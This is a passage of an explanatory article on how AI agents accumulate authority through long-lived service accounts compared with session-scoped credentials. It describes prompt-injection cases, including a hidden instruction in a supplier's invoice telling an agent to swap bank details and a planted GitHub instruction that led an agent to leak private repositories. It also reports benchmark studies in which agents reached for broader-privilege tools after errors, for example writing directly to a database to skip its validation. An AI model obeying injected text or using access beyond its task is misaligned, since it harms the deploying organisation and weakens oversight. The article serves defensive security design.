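# Long-lived service accounts and session-scoped credentials for AI agents: how authority accumulates and how the risks compare

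## What is ambient authority, and how do agents get access?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model picks the next action, such as reading a file, querying a database, sending an email or making a payment, and other software carries it out. The action succeeds only if the receiving system accepts that the agent is allowed to take it, so whoever deploys the agent has to give it access. That access can range from a single account that stays open for months and serves every task to a new, narrower credential issued each time the agent starts work.

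For example, a company might use an agent to reconcile invoices. The agent reads invoices that suppliers email, compares them with purchase orders in the company's accounting system, and marks each invoice as matched or disputed. At first, every run uses one service account that the finance team set up at launch. Later, the company switches to a new credential for each session.

### Permissions, credentials and authority

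A credential is what a program presents to show that it may do something, such as a password, key or token. A permission is an action on a resource that the access rules directly allow an account to perform, such as reading one mailbox. A credential's scope is the full set of actions and resources it permits. Its lifetime runs from when it is issued until it expires or someone revokes it (ends it before its expiry date). *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission by its tool, operation, resource and scope (here in the narrower sense of limits on the target), and treats lifetime as a separate state that determines when the agent can reach the permission.

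A service account is an account used by software rather than a person, and it usually has standing permissions. Programs commonly log in to it with a long-lived credential, which stays valid across many tasks, for months or indefinitely. A session-scoped credential covers one session or task, permits a limited set of actions, and stops working when the session ends or soon after.

An agent can often bring about more than it has permission to do directly. Miller and Shapiro (2003) illustrate this in *Paradigm Regained* with two users of a Unix machine. Alice may read the password file, but Bob may not. If Alice can send Bob copies of the text without either of them breaking the system's rules, Bob has the authority to read the file even though he still lacks permission. The invoice agent can be in Bob's position. Suppose it has no permission to pay anyone, but a separate payment program pays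 every invoice that the agent marks as matched. The agent can then move money by writing a word in a database field. Its effective authority, meaning everything it can bring about directly or through other credentials, systems and agents within its reach, extends to the company's bank account, although nobody put the agent on the bank's access list. Yu and colleagues draw a related distinction between the authority granted to an agent and the authority it can reach. The two coincide in their simulation, which has no delegation paths, but they warn that an audit of a live system would have to test both.

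The usual rule for deciding how much access to give is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed it among eight design principles and said that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to examine if someone suspects misuse. Miller and Shapiro later pointed out that the rule could mean least permission or least authority, and they thought the difference enormous. A company could cut the invoice agent's permissions to three lines and still leave it able to act through the payment program.

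### What agents log in with

Agents mostly use the kinds of credentials that other software already used. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and found that no single type of credential is sufficient. The crudest is the static API key, a secret string that works for anyone who holds it. The service that receives the key cannot tell the legitimate agent from a hijacked copy. OAuth, a widely deployed standard, lets a user authorize an application to act on their behalf through a token with stated scopes, but a scope such as "send email" does not specify who may receive the email or for which task. A workload identity identifies a running program in a cloud environment, and a proof-of-possession token works only for a holder that can prove control of a matching key. Surapani and colleagues compare the four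 roughly as follows.

| Credential | How finely it limits access | How it ends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | By account or endpoint | By hand, irregularly | The task, the human sponsor, the period of validity, any sub-agents |
| OAuth token | By scope, audience and resource | Varies with the deployment | The detail of a task stated in ordinary language |
| Proof-of-possession token | As for the delegated token, plus control of a key | With the token or the key | Whether the action belongs to the task |
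| Workload identity | By program and environment | Short life, easy to replace | Which user the program is acting for |

Companies used service accounts long before they had agents, and the accounts suited earlier software reasonably well. As Surapani and colleagues observe, a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources chosen in advance. An agent chooses among its tools while it runs, lets the output of one tool influence the next choice, and may hand parts of the job to other agents. An administrator could read a conventional program's code to learn which of its permissions it would ever use, but can't do the same for an agent. The permission list, which tends to grow in a long-lived account, therefore becomes the main guide to what the agent might do.

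The software that connects agents to tools can widen their access further. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to find and call tools on a server. According to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent that has authenticated to an MCP server implicitly gains access to every tool the server exposes, with no separate check for each. If the invoice agent connects to an accounting server to read purchase orders, it can also edit suppliers' bank details if the server has a tool for that.

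### Doors without keys

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". In its example, a Unix program opens a file by calling `open()` with the file's name and the type of access it needs, such as reading, but presents no credential. The operating system checks the file's permissions against the account the program is running under, then allows or refuses the call. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone judged worthy. The program's authority comes from the account it runs under and applies to every request it makes, so a request need not name the permission it relies on.

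The alternative to ambient authority is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. Unix also has something close to this, and Miller and Shapiro compare the two approaches using two commands that each copy a file.

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two names to the copying program. The program has to open the files itself, so it must run with the right to read and write any file that the user might have named.
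- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` makes the command shell open both files first. The copying program receives two handles to open files, known as file descriptors, and needs no other access to do its job.

In practice `cat` also runs with all of the user's authority. But the second command would still work without that authority, whereas the first would break.

Tool calls by agents tend to resemble `cp`, which takes file names and opens the files with the user's permissions. In the arrangement that Surapani and colleagues describe, the model sees a list of tools and writes a structured request, which the host program executes. If the host also attaches the credential, the model only names what it wants, and the credential supplies the right to have it. When the host attaches the same token to every request, the authority is effectively ambient for the model, even though a token is not ambient in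 a narrow sense, since a program has to present it.

Shared accounts add another difficulty because access lists need stable names to refer to. Miller and colleagues explain that systems built on these lists therefore give rights to broad units such as user accounts, and they knew of no such system that treated each running process as a separate party. When the invoice agent runs twice under one service account, once to check a disputed bill and once to close the month, the accounting system applies the same set of rights to both runs.

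### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers had modified a compiler to collect usage statistics in a file in the system directory, so they gave the compiler a licence to write in that directory, which also held the billing file. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the company's billing information.

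Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used its own licence to write the statistics and the authority of whoever ran it to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one applied. The engineers tried adding a system call that let a program switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. With capabilities, the compiler would hold a direct reference to the statistics file, and the user would have to pass in a reference to the output file. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no such reference to pass.

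This remedy has limits, which matter more for agents than they did for compilers. Miller and colleagues note that separate keys help only if the program remembers what each key is for, rather than trying every key until one fits. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved, for a small formal programming language, that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. Capabilities stop many attacks in which the attacker explicitly designates the target, but not all of those in which the designation is implicit, for instance where the attacker's input merely influences what the deputy does with its own rights. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities stop every such attack, but these left the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

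An agent that reads text from outsiders is in the compiler's position, and in some ways a worse one. Prompt injection is text that causes an agent reading it to follow an outsider's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. In a database, developers can permanently separate commands from data. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so he doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection in the same way, and he calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy".

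For the invoice agent, the attack might be a line of white text on a supplier's bill with an instruction to replace the bank account number on file. The supplier cannot edit the accounting records, but the agent can if its service account has that permission, and the accounting system will receive a valid request from a valid account. The attack is also easier than in Hardy's example, because the supplier only has to send an invoice, while Hardy's user had to run the compiler. Capabilities would not solve the problem, because the hidden line does not need to give the agent anything to open. It only has to influence which of its existing rights the agent uses, which looks much like the implicit case in the proof by Rajani and colleagues. David C concludes that designers should assume an attacker can directly use any tool the model can call, and should constrain those tools with ordinary, deterministic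 software. He also recommends a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges.

The outsider may also be the agent's own user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access to the personnel database and the employee does not, so if the agent answers, it lends the employee its access. Models are prone to this, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent to the rights shared by every person and program in the chain that delegated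 the task. This would block the salary request, but it would not block the hidden line in the invoice if the clerk who started the run is allowed to change bank details, since everyone in the chain would then have the permission the attacker wants.

### Lifetime, scope and ambience

People often speak of "short-lived, least-privilege credentials" as though the phrase described one thing. It describes two, and leaves out a third.

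A credential's lifetime is how long it remains valid. If the finance team issued the invoice agent a key in January and nobody has revoked it, a thief who finds it in an old log file in October can still use it. He couldn't use a token that expired when the January batch finished.

A credential's scope determines what an agent can access and do with it. A credential that can only read purchase orders does not let a hijacked agent change a bank account number, however long the credential lasts.

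Authority is ambient when an agent can use it without naming a specific grant in each request. Suppose an agent holds one grant for reading the invoice mailbox and another for editing supplier records. If the host program supplies whichever grant a request needs, an instruction hidden in an email can lead the agent to use both. If each request has to name its grant, the host can refuse the editing grant to any step whose job is to read mail.

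Each of these can change independently of the others. A one-hour token may open the entire accounting system and be sent with every request the agent makes, in which case an injected instruction that arrives within the hour can do as much with it as with a permanent key. A permanent key may open only one file, so someone who steals it can keep using it but can reach only that file. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that agents carry task-scoped capabilities instead of ambient credentials, and that each capability specify its resource, the allowed operation, any bounds on parameters or values, its expiry, whether the holder may delegate it, and what approval it requires. Moving the company's invoice agent from the service account to session credentials is certain to change the expiry, but the other five items depend on what the company writes into the new credential.

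## How does a long-lived service account gain authority?

A service account can start with only the access its first job needs and end up with far more. Administrators add permissions for new jobs and leave the old ones in place. The account's reach can also grow without any change to its permission list, such as when a connected server gains a tool, new mail arrives in a mailbox the account can read, or someone saves a password in a folder it can read. A reviewer who checks only the list will miss this growth.

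Both happen in the invoice agent's first year. The agent always needs `mail.read` to open the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, and `ledger.write` to look up purchase orders and mark invoices in the accounting system. In the second quarter, the finance team wants it to look for duplicate suppliers, so an administrator adds `supplier.read`. In the third quarter, a clerk goes on leave, and the agent gets `payment.draft` to prepare payments for a manager to approve. In the fourth quarter, the auditors ask for signed contracts to go with the larger invoices, so the agent gets `drive.read` for the company's shared drive, where the contracts are kept. It needs each added permission for only one quarter, but nobody removes any of them.

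| Quarter | Added | The work needs | The account holds | No longer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `mail.read`, `ledger.write` | 2 | 2 | None |
| 2 | `supplier.read` | 3 | 3 | None |
| 3 | `payment.draft` | 3 | 4 | `supplier.read` |
| 4 | `drive.read` | 3 | 5 | `supplier.read`, `payment.draft` |

The table leaves out a deployment key that an engineer once saved on the shared drive. Anyone who has the key can install new versions of the company's software on its servers. The agent has been able to read that file since October, but its permission list doesn't include the key's powers.

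### Grants that nobody removes

Stale permissions like these long predate AI agents. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) studied an organization with several hundred thousand users and machines, and worked with its IT administrators to find privileges that could be removed without disrupting anyone's work. Some were left over from old roles. For example, an administrator had moved from one set of servers to another, and nobody had revoked the rights on the old set. Others came from grants to large groups. An administrator might give a whole existing group access to a machine because the team demonstrating new technology on it had not yet picked a presenter, and then forget to revoke the access.

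Both decisions made sense at the time. Dunagan and colleagues blame the combined effect of many "locally reasonable decisions", and say that large organizations had no tools to detect when those decisions together created an unacceptable risk.

The incentives also favour adding permissions over removing them. If an account lacks a permission, a job fails and someone complains the same day, whereas an unnecessary permission breaks nothing. Removing one takes work, because even a trivial change means checking with everyone it might affect. That check is harder with an agent, because the logs might show that the invoice agent last used `supplier.read` in June, but not whether it will use it again in March.

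A service account with no end date doesn't force anyone to check whether it still needs its permissions. Many companies change the account's key regularly as a precaution, but that doesn't force a check either, because the new key opens the same account with the same permissions.

### Growth without a new grant

A company may approve an agent with one set of tools and connect others later. Many are available. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories, with a growing share that take actions. An agent can also gain tools without the company connecting anything new. If the people who maintain the company's accounting server add a tool for merging supplier records, an agent already connected to that server may be able to call it the same day. The agent's account may need no extra permission, because a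 tool server can carry out the request with its own credential.

Permissions can also stay fixed while the data they cover grows. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code in repositories. If the user logs it in with an older type of token that has the broad `repo` scope, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in every repository the user can access. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. Suppose the user had access to three repositories when she created the token and has since gained access to 27 more. The assistant can now reach all 30, even though nobody has changed the token.

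The invoice agent's `mail.read` permission works the same way. In January it gave access to a nearly empty mailbox. By December the mailbox holds a year of suppliers' bank details and price negotiations, along with whatever else people sent to that address. `drive.read` covers every file that colleagues save on the shared drive after the audit.

A service account also accumulates permissions when agents share it, much as it does over time. Suppose the finance team runs an expenses agent under the invoice agent's account to save paperwork, and the expenses agent needs `card.read` and `payroll.write`. The account now needs every permission that either agent needs. In the first quarter that would have been four, although neither agent needed more than two. An instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice could then cause the invoice agent to change payroll data, which its own work doesn't require.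 Sharing also makes it harder to identify and remove unneeded permissions. The payroll system's log shows that the account used `payroll.write`, but not necessarily which agent made the request, and a permission looks active as long as any of the agents uses it.

### The take-grant model

The deployment key gives the invoice agent authority that does not appear in its permission list. The take-grant model, a formal model that Lipton and Snyder published in 1977 after an earlier paper with Jones, describes how such authority builds up one step at a time. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) extended the model from rights to information.

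The model represents a system as a graph. Each point is either a subject (something active, such as a user) or an object (something passive, such as a file). An arrow from one point to another is labeled with the rights the first holds over the second: read, write, take or grant. Four rules define how the graph can change.

- **Take:** if x may take from y, and y holds a right over z, x can acquire that right.
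- **Grant:** if x may grant to y, and x holds a right over z, x can give that right to y.
- **Create:** x can create a new point and give itself any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can delete rights that it holds over y.

The rules combine in ways that are easy to overlook. In one of Bishop and Snyder's examples, a can grant rights to c but cannot take rights from c, yet a can still obtain c's right over b if c cooperates. First, a creates a new object, d, with take and grant rights over it, and gives c the right to grant to d. Then c grants its right over b to d, and a takes that right from d.

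A theorem gives the exact conditions for such transfers. A point p can come to hold a right over q if and only if some point s already holds that right and a suitable route joins s to p. The route runs through clusters of subjects joined by take or grant arrows, which may point either way. Between clusters, it may pass through objects, but only along certain patterns of take arrows with at most one grant arrow. At the ends of the route, another subject may act for p by granting it rights, or for s by taking rights from it. A program can check these conditions in time proportional to the size of the graph.

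Bishop and Snyder call a transfer under these rules de jure, because the recipient gains a right of its own. They added de facto transfer, in which someone gets the information without the right. In their example, Baker and Charlie can both read and write a shared mailbox file. Charlie copies a private file into it and Baker reads the copy, though Baker never gains permission to read the original. If a third user, Abel, may take rights from Baker, Abel can take the right to read the mailbox and see what Charlie thought he was sending only to Baker. Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction between permission and authority from the one between de jure and de facto transfer.

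The model needs one adjustment to fit the invoice agent, because it separates reading a file from taking rights from it. A deployment key, like a static API key, usually works for anyone who has a copy, so the right to read a file containing such a key amounts to the right to take the key's rights. The agent can read the file that holds the deployment key, so it can acquire the right to replace the payment program if it also has a tool that can send a request to the server. The administrator who added `drive.read` probably thought it was the mildest of the year's additions, since it doesn't let the agent change anything on the drive.

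The model may exaggerate how far authority can spread because it assumes that everyone cooperates perfectly, which Bishop and Snyder thought prudent but perhaps not very realistic. Miller and Shapiro objected more strongly, arguing that an analysis based only on the arrangement of permissions treats every program as hostile. Such an analysis can show only that Bob will never gain access or that he might. An analysis that also considers what the programs actually do is more precise. For instance, if the payment program only ever reads one database field, an analyst can rule out most of the routes through it.

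Checking the programs' code is less useful when one of them is a language model that reads strangers' email. An analyst cannot establish from the code that the agent will leave the deployment key alone, and a prompt injection may get it to cooperate in a transfer. The assumption of full cooperation therefore describes the danger more accurately for the agent than for a compiler or a clerk. Bishop and Snyder suggested counting how many parties would have to conspire in a transfer, reasoning that larger conspiracies are harder to arrange, but for the deployment key the agent needs no accomplice inside the company.

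### Identity snowballs

Dunagan and colleagues used a similar graph to work out how far an attacker could spread through a real organization. They introduced the term "identity snowball" for an attack in which the attacker starts on one machine, uses the identities of the people logged in there to take over other machines, and repeats the process on those.

Their example uses Kerberos, a common system for logging in across a network. When Alice logs in, her computer obtains a ticket that lets it make requests on her behalf, and stores the ticket so that she doesn't have to keep entering her password. An attacker who controls the computer can also use the ticket. He looks for machines on which Alice has administrative rights, for example by searching her email for machine names, and uses those rights to install a program on them. Then he waits for other people to log in to those machines and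 collects their tickets. None of these steps exploits a flaw in Kerberos.

The researchers collected eight and a half days of data in March 2007, covering 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and about 4.5 million links between machines, accounts and groups. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those that someone had logged in to. From 981 of them, the graph showed a path to more than 1,000 others. The true reach may have been much greater, since the researchers capped the published count at 1,000 for confidentiality. No one carried out attacks along these paths, and a firewall might have blocked some of them.

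Destroying the tickets quickly would not have contained the spread. In a separate test, the researchers assumed that every ticket vanished immediately after login, so the attacker could steal one only if he already controlled the machine when the user logged in. From the median starting machine, he could still reach over 700 others within a day and over 1,000 within four days, because the users whose tickets he stole had administrative rights on so many machines.

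Removing rights and restricting logins did far more. The researchers' software suggested the changes that would cut the most paths, and a person accepted or rejected them. After ten rounds, which took less than three hours in total, only 41 of 1,000 starting machines gave an attacker a path to more than 1,000 others. Much of the early gain came from withdrawing administrative rights that groups of thousands of accounts held on some machines. Other changes dealt with scripts that used one powerful account to log in to many machines, so that an attacker who controlled any of those machines could use the account to take over the rest. Those accounts are the study's nearest equivalent to an agent's service account. The published tally doesn't count leftovers from old roles separately, so we can't tell how much of the danger came from stale rights and how much from broad rights still in use.

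In 2009 the researchers knew of no snowball attack on a large company's internal network. SpecterOps (2025), a security company, uses the term for an intrusion by Storm-0501, a ransomware group. It says the attackers repeatedly stole credentials until they controlled the victim's Windows network, then crossed into its cloud accounts through weaknesses in the accounts that synchronize the two. It argues that products for managing access rights could not have stopped this, because they track the permissions a company has explicitly granted and not the chains of access that follow from them. SpecterOps sells software for finding such chains, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the invoice agent's permission list also leaves them out.

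For an agent, the snowball attack would continue from the deployment key. An attacker who gets the agent to use the key reaches a server, which may hold credentials for a database or another agent's account. In the 2007 data, an attacker sometimes had to wait for the right person to log in, whereas a long-lived service account is available at any hour.

### Harmless apart, harmful together

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish the contents. Checking any single call would have found nothing unusual, because the danger came from the agent's combined ability to read text from strangers, read private data and send information out, which is known as the "lethal trifecta".

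One proposal is to set a ceiling for all agents, based on a guideline called the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an agent should not have untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that changes something or communicates with the outside in the same session. The invoice agent starts the year with two of these, if we count its purchase orders as routine rather than sensitive. Its mailbox supplies untrusted input, and `ledger.write` lets it change records. In the second quarter it gains the third, because `supplier.read` gives it access to the suppliers' bank details. The account has no unused permissions at that point, so a review that looked only for those would have passed it.

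By the fourth quarter, a thief could use the two leftover permissions together. The thief could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to look up a regular supplier and draft a payment in that supplier's name to a different bank account. `supplier.read` cannot move money, but it lets the agent fill in the supplier's correct name and address. The manager who approves payments is more likely to accept that draft than one with an unfamiliar name, which they would probably reject.

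Approving requests one at a time makes such combinations hard to notice. Two permissions form one pair, while five form ten. The administrator who added `drive.read` created four new pairs by approving a single line. Remembered approvals, which store a user's consent for later use, can also build up one at a time.

### Ordinary service accounts drift too

A sceptical administrator could point out that little of this is new. The take-grant model is nearly fifty years old, and the organization in the snowball study accumulated its excess rights without any AI agents. The administrator could then ask why the invoice agent's two stale permissions should cause more concern than those of a ten-year-old backup script.

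A backup script runs the same commands every night. It will not start using its surplus permissions by itself, though an attacker who takes over the account or changes the code could use them. Parkinson and colleagues note that excess authority tends to persist because most of the people and programs that hold it never use it. An agent, however, chooses its actions as it runs, so it could use anything it can access the next time a task goes badly.

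Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how often agents take such options. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three of the tools have modest privileges and three have broader ones. In one scenario, an agent has to change the name of an employee's manager. It can go through the normal personnel system, which validates and logs the change, or write directly to the database and bypass those checks. The benchmark imitates everyday trouble by making the first call to each modest-privilege tool fail with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. The main measure is how often, within five turns, an agent uses a broader-privilege tool before it has tried all the modest ones.

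Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to under 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably lower the rate. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after such training, and the rate fell slightly in one and rose by ten points in the other.

Much of the behaviour behind those figures was a reaction to failure rather than a preference for powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool at once in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models and checked three of them with the errors switched off. Without the errors, two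 Qwen models that had chosen a powerful tool too early in 57% and 63% of scenarios used one in 8% and 6%. The rerun also gave a much lower rate for Llama-3.1-8B, 12.9% compared with 55.9% in the original study, so individual rates may depend heavily on the setup.

In another respect, the main measure is too lenient. It doesn't count the use of a powerful tool once an agent has tried all three modest tools, though each would have worked on a second attempt. When Parkinson and colleagues counted any use of a powerful tool, the rate rose from 18.0% to 87.3% for Kimi K2.5 and from 18.6% to 62.9% for DeepSeek-v3.2. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose only from 1.5% to 7.9%, largely because the model tended to stop and report the errors, and it completed only a fifth of the tasks.

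Telling an agent to avoid unnecessarily powerful tools helps, but only partly. Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool with its privilege level and added an instruction to use the least powerful one that would do the job. In one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, this cut premature use of powerful tools from 38.4% to 2.9%. The model still used one eventually in 39.3% of scenarios, down from 77.2%. They conclude that such labels can supplement outside enforcement but not replace it.

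Neither study gave an agent an account with a year of leftover access, and developers have since released successors to several of the models, so the percentages are a poor guide to what any particular agent will do today. But the studies do show the sceptical administrator that an agent may use surplus access with no attacker involved. If the accounting system is down one evening in December, the backup script will fail and log an error, but the invoice agent may look for a copy of the purchase orders on the shared drive, where the deployment key is stored.

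## How do session-scoped credentials work?

On the December evening when the accounting system is down, the invoice agent can read the shared drive instead because its account holds `drive.read` for the audit, though matching invoices doesn't require that permission. A credential issued only for that run could omit `drive.read`, and the drive would then reject the agent's first request.

### From request to expiry

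Suppose the company starts the agent at nine each morning to match the previous day's invoices. The agent's runtime, the software that launches and runs it, gets and uses a credential in five steps.

1. The runtime contacts an issuer, the service that hands out credentials, and proves which program it is.
2. The issuer checks what company policy allows that program to do for this job. The morning run needs to read the mailbox and mark invoices.
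3. The issuer returns a signed token for each system the agent will call. The accounting token states its audience (the accounting system), its scope (`ledger.write`) and its end time (ten o'clock).
4. The runtime attaches the token to each request. Before acting, the accounting system checks the signature, the audience, the time and whether the scope covers the request.
5. After ten o'clock the accounting system refuses the token, and the next morning's run starts again from the first step.

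The first step identifies the requester, and the second determines what it is allowed to do. Surapani and colleagues warn against confusing the two, because knowing which agent sent a request doesn't establish that the agent is allowed to act for a particular person or task. The two steps also don't guarantee a narrow credential, since the policy in the second step may list all five permissions that the old service account had accumulated.

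The expiry time partly makes up for tokens being hard to revoke. A service that checks only the token's signature and the time cannot detect that the company has cancelled the token. Unless the service also checks with the issuer, a stolen token works until it expires.

Engineers from OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies want to build this sequence for agents with workload identity and OAuth instead of defining new protocols. They make this proposal in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet's main standards body.

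### Proving which program is asking

If the runtime had to identify itself with a password, the company would still have a long-lived secret to protect. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, can avoid this problem. According to *AI Identity*, SPIFFE's companion software, SPIRE, verifies properties of the requesting process before issuing it a short-lived identity document, either a certificate or a signed token.

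The document identifies one running instance of a program, along with the machine and cloud account it runs under. A company can therefore tell apart thousands of copies of the same agent without registering each one. This helps with the shared-account problem, in which the accounting system applied the same rights to the invoice agent's dispute check and its month-end run. With separate identities, the issuer can give the two runs different tokens.

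But the identity document proves only that a trusted process is running and doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. A prompt injection doesn't change the process, so an agent following a hidden instruction in an invoice would still pass the check. *AI Identity* rates SPIFFE as ready for production use, but only for identity, and the permissions have to come from somewhere else.

### Narrowing a role

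Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lets an administrator define a role, a named set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. The program calls an operation named `AssumeRole` and receives temporary credentials. It can also pass a session policy, a second list of permissions for this session only. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives the rule for combining them:

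session permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy

The session gets only the permissions that both the role and the session policy allow. In AWS's example, a role may list the contents of a storage area called `productionapp` and read, write and delete the files in it. The session policy allows only listing, reading and writing, so the session cannot delete anything. A session policy cannot grant a permission that the role lacks. While using the role, the caller also gives up its original permissions, so they are not added to the role's.

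But the session policy is optional, and a session without one gets everything the role allows. Suppose the company turns the invoice agent's service account into a role and keeps adding permissions to it as before. By December, a session opened without a policy would hold all five permissions, no matter how short the session was. A session whose policy listed only `mail.read` and `ledger.write` would hold just those two in both January and December, even though the role had accumulated more.

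Someone other than the agent should write the session policy, because an agent that has read a malicious email could request all of the role's permissions. The program that calls `AssumeRole` keeps its permission to call it again after the session ends.

### Acting for a user and holding a key

The accounting system may need to identify the clerk the agent is working for. OAuth token exchange, a standard published as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another that names two parties. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes them as the subject, on whose behalf the request is made, and the actor, who is making it. The runtime could exchange the clerk's login token for one that names the clerk as subject and the invoice agent as actor.

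A service that receives both the user's name and the agent's can check both sets of rights, so the personnel database could refuse an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. Longer chains are harder to check. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, and that agent passes part to a third, each handover should narrow the permitted actions. According to *AI Identity*, no deployed standard lets a service verify the whole chain.

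Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. An attacker who copies the invoice agent's accounting token from a log at half past nine can use it from another computer until ten. The DPoP standard prevents this by tying the token to a private key that the client holds. The client signs a small proof with the key for each request, and the service checks that the proof matches the key named in the token, so a copied token is useless without the key. Ganesan notes that OAuth 2.1 and MCP authorization issue bearer tokens by default.

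Ganesan's own design puts the key in secure hardware, under the control of a separate program that the model cannot read. The runtime takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model can ask for an action but cannot choose which service the signature is valid for. Before issuing a short-lived token bound to the key, the service checks the signature, the permitted actions, the expiry date and a counter that must rise every time. If the counter fails to rise, the service revokes the key, because this suggests someone has cloned it.

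Ganesan has not built the full system, and its security argument is informal. Even if built as designed, it would only partly solve prompt injection, because an attacker who cannot steal the key can still persuade the agent to misuse any service it is allowed to call. For the invoice agent, DPoP would stop the thief with the log file, but it would not stop the agent from following the supplier's hidden instruction.

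### The MCP rules

MCP has its own version of the issuing sequence, but the authorization rules in its current specification, dated 28 July 2026, are optional (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). A tool server that runs as a local program beside the agent should not follow them and should instead take its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings on that machine. Those credentials may well include a long-lived API key.

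The rules apply to servers that the agent reaches over the web. The agent's client software sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and should list the scopes it needs. The client then opens a login page where the user can approve access, and the authorization server, acting as the issuer, sends back an access token. The client must name the tool server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other server. This keeps a token for the company's calendar server from working on its accounting server.

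If the tool server needs to call another service, it must not forward the client's token and has to obtain a separate one. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also recommends short-lived access tokens to limit the damage from leaks, but doesn't require them. The authorization server may issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens.

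The invoice agent starts at nine with nobody at a browser, so it can't use the login page. The Model Context Protocol project has optional extensions for background programs like this and for companies that want to manage access centrally.

The standard procedure for adding permissions during a session is less reassuring. Suppose the invoice agent has a token for `ledger.write` and comes across two suppliers with nearly the same name. It tries to look them up, and the server replies that it needs `supplier.read`. Under the rules for this case, known as step-up authorization, the client asks for a new token covering

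new request = scopes requested before ∪ scopes needed now

When a client steps up, it requests its existing scopes along with the new ones, because a server may list only the scopes for the current operation, and requesting those alone would lose the permissions the client needs for the rest of its work. The procedure has no step for dropping a scope once the operation is over. The agent finishes with the two suppliers in a minute but can go on reading supplier records until the token expires. The client will also include that scope the next time it steps up. The user or the authorization server can refuse the larger request. If they keep approving these requests, the session accumulates permissions in an hour much as the service account did in a year.

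### Scopes and tasks

Even a scope that the agent needs usually permits more than the task requires. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the fact that an OAuth scope names an operator, such as "transfer money", while a task implies a specific operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". The bank can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers. If the user agrees, an agent that sends $1,000 to someone else is still within its scope.

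Making scopes finer doesn't solve this, in their view, because covering every combination of amount and recipient would take an unmanageable number of scopes. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets a client specify exact values in a request, but someone has to know those values in advance, and nobody does when the task is to pay a quarter of a credit card balance that the agent hasn't looked up yet. Asking the user to confirm each call is safe in principle, but people tire of checking many small requests and turn on automatic approval.

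Sharma and colleagues propose a system called PAuth, in which the user's request itself sets the limits. In their example, the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the text, and both banks receive it. A language model at Chase translates it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then extracts the part that determines the call Chase should expect, which they call a slice:

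`Chase.transfer(user's account, Citi account, Citi balance / 4)`, provided that the balance is over $1,000

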